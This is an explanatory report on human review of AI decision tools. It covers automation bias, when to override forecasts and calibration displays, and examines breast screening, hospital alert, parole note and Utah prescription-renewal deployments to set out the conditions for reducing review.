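*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a pattern that matters more than the average. Combining people with an AI usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were clearest on decisions, while combinations gained on creative work. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall loss or gain.

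Requiring doctors and a system together to be more accurate than either alone is a demanding standard for a system under development. A hospital that has just installed a system doesn't know whether it or the doctors are more accurate on local patients. Until the hospital knows, using both protects it from relying only on the less accurate one, even if the combination is somewhat less accurate than the better of the two.

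### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers with automation bias either overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm or act on a false alarm despite evidence against it. Experts do this too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

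Looking for more evidence does not always help. In one of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who searched online to check long answers from the language model GPT-4 became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Ben Green, who co-authored the experiments on defendants and borrowers, cites research in a later paper that found training and explicit instructions to verify the system do not remove the bias either.

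The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake may stop following it even when it is more accurate than they are.

Rare errors are hard to find, even for reviewers with no bias towards the machine. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing there" and stop looking sooner. Something similar probably happens to a reviewer whose system is right 99 times in 100.

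Time pressure and complicated tasks also make people rely more on a system, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Accepting an output takes a second, while finding evidence against it can take many minutes, so a reviewer with a long queue will tend to skip the search.

### When an override is worth making

More time would not have helped participants who had only the information the model had. A reviewer with the same information can improve on a model only by using it better, which people seldom do. Recchia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. They suggest that on factual questions, people may simply have answered what they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more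 of what people know.

Extra information justifies an override only if it is strong enough to move the risk across the threshold for action. The strength of a clue is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among people who have the event than among people who do not. To justify an override,

likelihood ratio needed = odds at the threshold ÷ odds of the forecast

The invented hospital treats patients whose risk is above 20% (odds of 1 to 4). For a patient with a calibrated forecast of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to reach that threshold, the clue must be at least 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't. Suppose a nurse sees that the patient is confused, and confusion occurs in 30% of patients who deteriorate and 10% of the others. The ratio is 3, which raises the risk to 25%, so the nurse is right to override the forecast.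 For a patient with a forecast of 3%, the ratio would have to be about 8. Confusion raises that patient's risk only to 8.5%, so the nurse should not override the forecast.

This works only if the forecast does not already reflect the clue, and radiologists seem to overlook that condition. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), an interview with the economist Alex Moehring, describes the disappointing results of giving AI to radiologists and fact-checkers. In the radiology experiment, Moehring and his co-authors found that patient histories improved diagnoses but AI predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

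Information that the algorithm lacks can also mislead human reviewers. The bail judges who beat the algorithm paid attention to aggravating circumstances and to charges of violence against adults. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to whether someone will misbehave before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this evidence suggestive because the sample is small.

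### Showing the system's confidence

Better calibration has not reliably led to better decisions, although showing reviewers a system's calibrated confidence should help them decide which outputs to rely on and which to check more closely.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou modelled how people respond to advice, then displayed the AI's confidence as higher than it really was. People's final answers improved because many had been giving good advice too little weight. This method would be hard to use in a hospital, because staff who compare a forecast with a treatment threshold need the true number, and they might stop trusting the system once they learned that the displayed confidence was inflated.

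In 2024, Shiye Cao, Anqi Liu and Chien-Ming Huang tested displays of confidence in a skin cancer screening task. Showing people calibrated uncertainty helped them adjust how much they relied on the system when the display also gave the figure as a frequency, such as 7 cases out of 10, but was not enough on its own.

Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez offer a deeper explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). Calibration is an average over everyone who gets the same number, while a reviewer also has a view of her own about each case. Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients with calibrated forecasts and is worried about half of them:

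| Forecast | Is the doctor worried? | Patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| 30% | No | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| 40% | Yes | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| 40% | No | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The forecasts of 30% and 40% are both right on average, but among the patients who worry the doctor, those with the 30% forecast are at greater risk. If treatment is worthwhile above a 45% risk, she should treat the patients she worries about who have a 30% forecast, but not those who have a 40% forecast. Hardly anyone would discover such a rule, because it means treating patients with the lower forecast rather than the higher one.

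The remedy is to calibrate the forecasts separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The doctor would then see 50%, 10%, 40% and 40%, and a higher number would always mean a higher risk. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that this is enough to make a sensible rule possible. In 2025 they and their colleagues tested the idea on 703 people playing an online card game with an AI adviser, and the adjustment led to better decisions. But a card game has simple, known odds, and to make the same adjustment a hospital would first have to collect its doctors' judgments on many patients before showing them any forecasts.

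### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often treat a risky algorithm as acceptable if people oversee it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight that the rules require. Green argues that the rules therefore let agencies feel justified in adopting flawed tools, and shift blame from the managers who chose the tool to front-line staff who have little power to fix it.

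One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. The court required a written list of warnings about the score and relied on judges' discretion to guard against its errors. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve decisions only by influencing them, so there is no reason to use one that may only support decisions judges would have made anyway.

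Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval. An agency that trusts a tool only if staff override it often should improve the tool or drop it.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than this argument implies. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, and much of the evidence for harmful overrides, including Green's own, comes from lay participants. The Dane County judges did better than the recommendations they were given. But Green's main point still holds, because a law that requires a reviewer but no proof that the reviewer catches errors will allow both good and bad arrangements.

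### Designs that might improve review

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead conclude from the Allegheny fault that designers should make it easier for people to notice and correct mistakes, because every system will sometimes fail. Three measures for doing this come up often, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Having reviewers make their own judgment first** has the most direct support. Participants in the experiments on defendants and borrowers did best when they made their own forecast before seeing the model's. This order also cut the racial gap in the model's influence by about 80%. Part of the gain came from practice, because people's first forecasts improved as they saw more of the model's answers, but they did not become better at judging the model's accuracy. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports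 two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment.

Other tests of having reviewers judge a case before they see the forecast have had mixed results, as Fogliato and colleagues note. This order also requires a full judgment on every case, and reviewers who are short of time may enter a careless first answer just to see the forecast. A related approach shows people the arguments for both answers. When Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people and a model that was right 75% of the time, people did better where the model was wrong, but not overall.

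**Planted test errors** keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Airport X-ray machines already insert fake weapons into images of real bags. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. That evidence comes from visual search, where every image has a right answer. A hospital could plant another patient's blood test in a record and see whether the reviewer notices, as long as it removes the test before anyone acts on it. It cannot plant a wrong forecast this way, because no single case can prove a 30% forecast wrong. Planting data errors would still let the hospital measure how often reviewers catch them, which few organisations have measured.

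The evidence for **workload limits** is indirect. Reviews of automation bias find that it gets worse as mental load increases, and the fatigue-aware method described earlier improved results with simulated reviewers. Neither shows how many forecasts a nurse can review in a shift before her judgment gets worse. A hospital could test this by randomly varying the length of the queue and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch.

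### A correct check that failed

Even a reviewer who catches an error may not prevent the harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was waiting outside after football practice. He had been holding a crumpled crisp packet. Staff in the school district's safety department looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert.

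According to news reports at the time, the principal had received the alert but missed the cancellation. She told the school's police officer about the alert, and he called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the student before they found out what had triggered the alert.

This case would count as a success in a study of reviewer accuracy, because the reviewers were right and quick. But the school received the alert before they had reached a decision, and cancelling it did not stop people who had already seen it from acting. The district could have held the alert until a reviewer confirmed it, which would have delayed the response if the gun had been real. Or it could have sent the alert immediately and required anyone calling the police to check with the reviewers first.

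## On what evidence have working systems reduced human review?

In Baltimore County, the gun alert reached the school before the reviewers had decided whether it was real. Other organisations deliberately let outputs take effect before anyone checks them, or check only a sample, because checking everything costs too much. They need evidence that the unchecked outputs will be good enough.

Four cases show what evidence organisations have relied on to reduce human review. Two of them, a Swedish breast screening trial and a study of hospital alerts, involve risk forecasts. The other two involve different kinds of decision support. Recidiviz's software writes notes of parole meetings, and Doctronic's decides whether to renew a prescription.

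| Case | Who reviews | What allows less review | What restores it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Radiologists | A low risk score | A failed safety check during the trial | Randomised trial |
| Hospital alerts | The team that answers the call | A high risk score | No rule reported | Association with fewer deaths |
| Meeting notes | Recidiviz staff | Error rates below set limits | A sustained rise in errors | The procedure, without error rates |
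| Prescription renewals | Doctronic's physicians | 250 checked prescriptions per drug group and state approval | A decision by the state | Physicians' agreement over five months |

A reviewer can find errors in a meeting note by comparing it with a recording, so the error rate from individual reviews is direct evidence of the notes' accuracy. Checking the accuracy of risk forecasts requires evidence from outcomes, which takes longer to collect. Of the four cases, only the breast screening trial used random assignment to compare reduced review with full review.

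### Breast screening in Sweden

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a risk score could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or screening with Transpara, commercial software that scores each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores and the areas the software marked as suspicious.

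Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Jessie Gommers and colleagues followed with results on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening but before the next one is due. Some of these are cancers the screening missed.

| | With the risk score | Ordinary double reading |
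|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have harmed the women.

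The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the risk score, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's main aim was to show that the new method was not much worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The result rules out an increase above 18%, or about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

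The trial tested the risk score and the marks on the images together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. It also covered one AI product in one part of Sweden, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The results support replacing two readers with one for most women, but they do not show that a programme could safely remove the remaining reader.

### Automatic hospital alerts

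A rapid response team goes to patients on ordinary wards whose condition is getting worse. Usually a nurse or doctor decides to call it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of AI-powered alerts that call the team automatically. They evaluated the alerts' introduction in practice and found that automatic notifications were associated with fewer inpatient deaths. The team also received more calls.

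No one checks the alarm before the automatic call goes out, but the team still examines the patient on arrival. A false alarm mainly wastes the team's time, unless it keeps them from a patient who needs them more.

An association does not prove that the alerts saved lives. A hospital that introduces them may also hire staff or retrain nurses, and its patients may be less ill than before. The extra calls can also lower the death rate among the patients the team visits without saving anyone. Suppose the team used to visit 100 patients, of whom 20 died, and the alerts add 100 milder cases, of whom 5 die. The death rate among visited patients falls from 20% to 12.5%. Counting deaths among all inpatients avoids this problem, but it doesn't rule out the effects of changes in staffing, training or how ill the patients are.

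Even proof that the alerts save lives would not show that a hospital should remove the nurse's check, because a system with human review can also be associated with fewer deaths. In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported on a similar system in Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California, where remote nurses reviewed each alert before contacting the hospital's team. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower, after adjustment, than among comparable patients at hospitals where the system was not yet running.

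A hospital could measure what the nurse's check adds by randomly assigning some wards to automatic calls and others to calls that a nurse has approved, then comparing deaths, delays and wasted visits.

### Meeting notes for parole officers

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit, makes software for prisons, probation and parole. Its Meetings tool transcribes an officer's conversation with a client and organises the important points. A wrong note can affect a client's liberty, for example by recording that the client uses drugs when they said they do not.

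Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes the four phases of the tool's release. The last two columns below follow from the weekly limits:

| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Most meetings per week | Notes people review | Notes nobody at Recidiviz reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
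| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 4 | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample | The rest |

Trained Recidiviz staff review the notes. In the first phase they have two business days to do so, so an officer could act on a wrong note before anyone finds the mistake. In the second phase, an AI evaluator starts checking the notes alongside the staff, and by the fourth phase it checks all of them.

Reviewers rate each note BAD, PARTIAL or GOOD. A BAD note could lead to the wrong official response. A PARTIAL note has significant mistakes that waste time or reduce trust, such as assigning a task to the wrong person. A GOOD note has only the small distortions that a human notetaker might introduce. To move to the next phase, the tool must keep both the BAD and PARTIAL rates below limits that become stricter with each phase. A sustained spike in errors sends it back a phase, even after full release.

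The third phase is the weakest point in this design. People review 10% of the notes, including every note the AI evaluator flags. Suppose it flags 16 of the week's 200 notes. Reviewers then have time for only four of the other 184, or 208 unflagged notes a year. If they found no serious errors in a year, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, by the rule of three, would still be about 1.4%, or two or three seriously wrong notes a week. A separate quota for unflagged notes would fix this.

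The return rule also becomes harder to apply as people review fewer notes. If 2% of notes were BAD, a random sample of 20 a week would contain about one every two or three weeks. If the rate doubled, the sample would contain about four every five weeks, and staff could need months to distinguish the increase from chance. The AI evaluator might detect it sooner, but only if it can detect the new kind of error. For this reason, Recidiviz continues to review a sample of GOOD notes after release.

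Inagaki does not give the error limits or any measured error rates, so the article explains how Recidiviz decides to reduce review but contains no evidence that the notes stay accurate afterwards.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

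Accounts of the review schedule differ. The terms that the parties signed in October 2025 are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
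3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The original 250 were therefore patients, not renewals in each drug class. The state later changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because 250 renewals spread over about 190 drugs would average fewer than two per drug, so a mistake that affected only one group could easily have gone unnoticed.

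Doctronic's own account of the later phases describes less human review than the signed agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. The agreement and the state's letter to the licensing board both require review of every decision in the second phase.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. For every 1,000 requests, they amount to roughly this:

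| Chatbot's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65, wanting more information |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87, finding it overly cautious (31%) |

TechTarget reports that physicians wanted information such as laboratory results to confirm that a renewal was appropriate before agreeing to it. The state welcomed the excess caution in a new system. Needless referrals take up physicians' time and may delay a patient's medicine, but they are usually less dangerous than a bad renewal.

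When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. The second opinions could only raise the figure from 91%, because nobody gave one on the renewals that the first physician had accepted, some of which a second physician might have rejected. To get a fair figure, the company would need second opinions on a random sample of all the renewals.

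Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, based on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, both it and the physician could wrongly conclude that the renewal was safe, so their agreement does not prove that patients came to no harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements between chatbot and physician as minor to moderate at most. An outside test had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the chatbot.

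The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter of 20 April, 11 members wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical judgment, because a patient may otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. That answers the concern about the first phase well, but it does not settle the board's objection to the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

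Other criticism preceded changes and may have prompted them. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or publishing results. The state has since published results, begun an outside evaluation and set up a working group with the licensing board.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. But seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and extending it requires a new decision by the state. The five-month results all come from a period of full review, so they cannot show how patients fare with less review.

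Utah has meanwhile expanded the wider programme. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

### Conditions for reducing review

A gate is a condition that a system must meet before people check fewer of its outputs. A sound one needs five things, and none of the four cases clearly has them all:

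| Requirement | Breast screening | Hospital alerts | Meeting notes | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance | Yes | None reported | Yes, but unpublished | A number of cases, with no published error limit |
| Errors weighted by harm | Yes, through interval cancers | Partly, through deaths | Yes | Partly, through risk ratings |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Follow-up of all women instead | Deaths counted instead | Yes, but possibly very few | Planned for the third phase |
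| Independent reviewers | Later diagnoses | Deaths need no reviewer | No, Recidiviz staff | No, but outside evaluation has begun |
| Fresh start after a model change | One version tested | None reported | Comparison of versions, but no restart rule | No rule in the agreement |

**A limit set in advance** prevents an organisation from deciding afterwards that its results are good enough. Besides the 20% margin, the breast screening researchers set a minimum for an early safety check. Screening with the risk score had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it found 6.1.

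The Doctronic agreement names several measures, including how often physicians agree with the chatbot and the share of requests it approves, but sets no figures that the company must reach. The company could raise the approval share by making the chatbot less cautious. Checking 250 cases shows only that physicians have done the checks.

Utah has set clearer limits for its acne pilot, run by Nolla Health. Physicians can move from reviewing prescriptions before they are issued to reviewing them afterwards only if they have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases, over hundreds of cases. The AI must also never have missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the request or refer the patient. However, 285 agreements in 300 cases would meet the 95% requirement with a 95% interval from about 92% to 97%, so the true agreement rate could still be below the limit.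 The state could require the lower end of the interval to be above the limit, as the READY test of clinical audits did.

The acne pilot also requires the company to report a critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then review every case again. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state can end the pilot or demand a plan to fix a problem, but no particular result automatically restores full review.

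**Weighting errors by harm** matters because an agreement rate can hide a dangerous mistake. Two chatbots could each agree with physicians 95% of the time, but one might ask for too few blood tests while the other overlooks lethal drug interactions. Recidiviz therefore sets separate limits for BAD and PARTIAL notes. Utah's risk ratings serve a similar purpose, but the company produced them after the disagreements occurred, and its agreement with the state does not tie them to a limit. The state has also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from Doctronic's list, which limits the possible harm without the need to estimate an error rate.

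**Random checks of unflagged cases** can find errors that the system did not recognise. In Utah, these would include renewals that the chatbot wrongly approved. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 is dangerous. A 10% sample would contain a dangerous renewal about once every five months, and six months of samples would have a 30% chance of containing none. With a 5% sample, that chance is 55%. Random samples can therefore reveal common errors but are a poor safeguard against rare, serious ones. Pharmacists and patients can also ask for a physician at any time, but this helps only if they notice something wrong.

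The breast screening trial avoided this problem by following all the women for two years. A hospital can count deaths among all its patients, whether or not an alert went off. Few organisations can track the effects of a wrong meeting note this way, because nobody may ever connect the note with a later decision about the client.

Independent reviewers should not gain from a good result or rely only on what the system shows them. Doctronic benefits if its physicians agree with its chatbot, whatever the physicians' intentions. In its first stage, the acne pilot requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription. This reduces the conflict of interest, but physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may still lean towards it. A better test would have another physician interview a random sample of patients and decide on each renewal without seeing the chatbot's answer.

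The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the chatbot as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is useful because physicians often disagree about good care. But it does not show that the chatbot is safe, since physicians who rely on the same incomplete history can agree and be wrong.

Recidiviz's published procedure does not include a return to full human review after a model change, although its staff run the same tests on the old and new versions and use the AI evaluator to compare the notes. This can catch known problems before release, but catching new ones depends on the evaluator recognising them. The tool should also return to full human review for a while after a major change, even if the error rate has not risen.

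Physicians found 31% of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. The tuned version would approve renewals for some patients whom the old version sent to a physician, and the old approvals provide the least evidence about those patients. If the company makes that change, physicians should check another 250 prescriptions in each affected drug group before the state allows less review.
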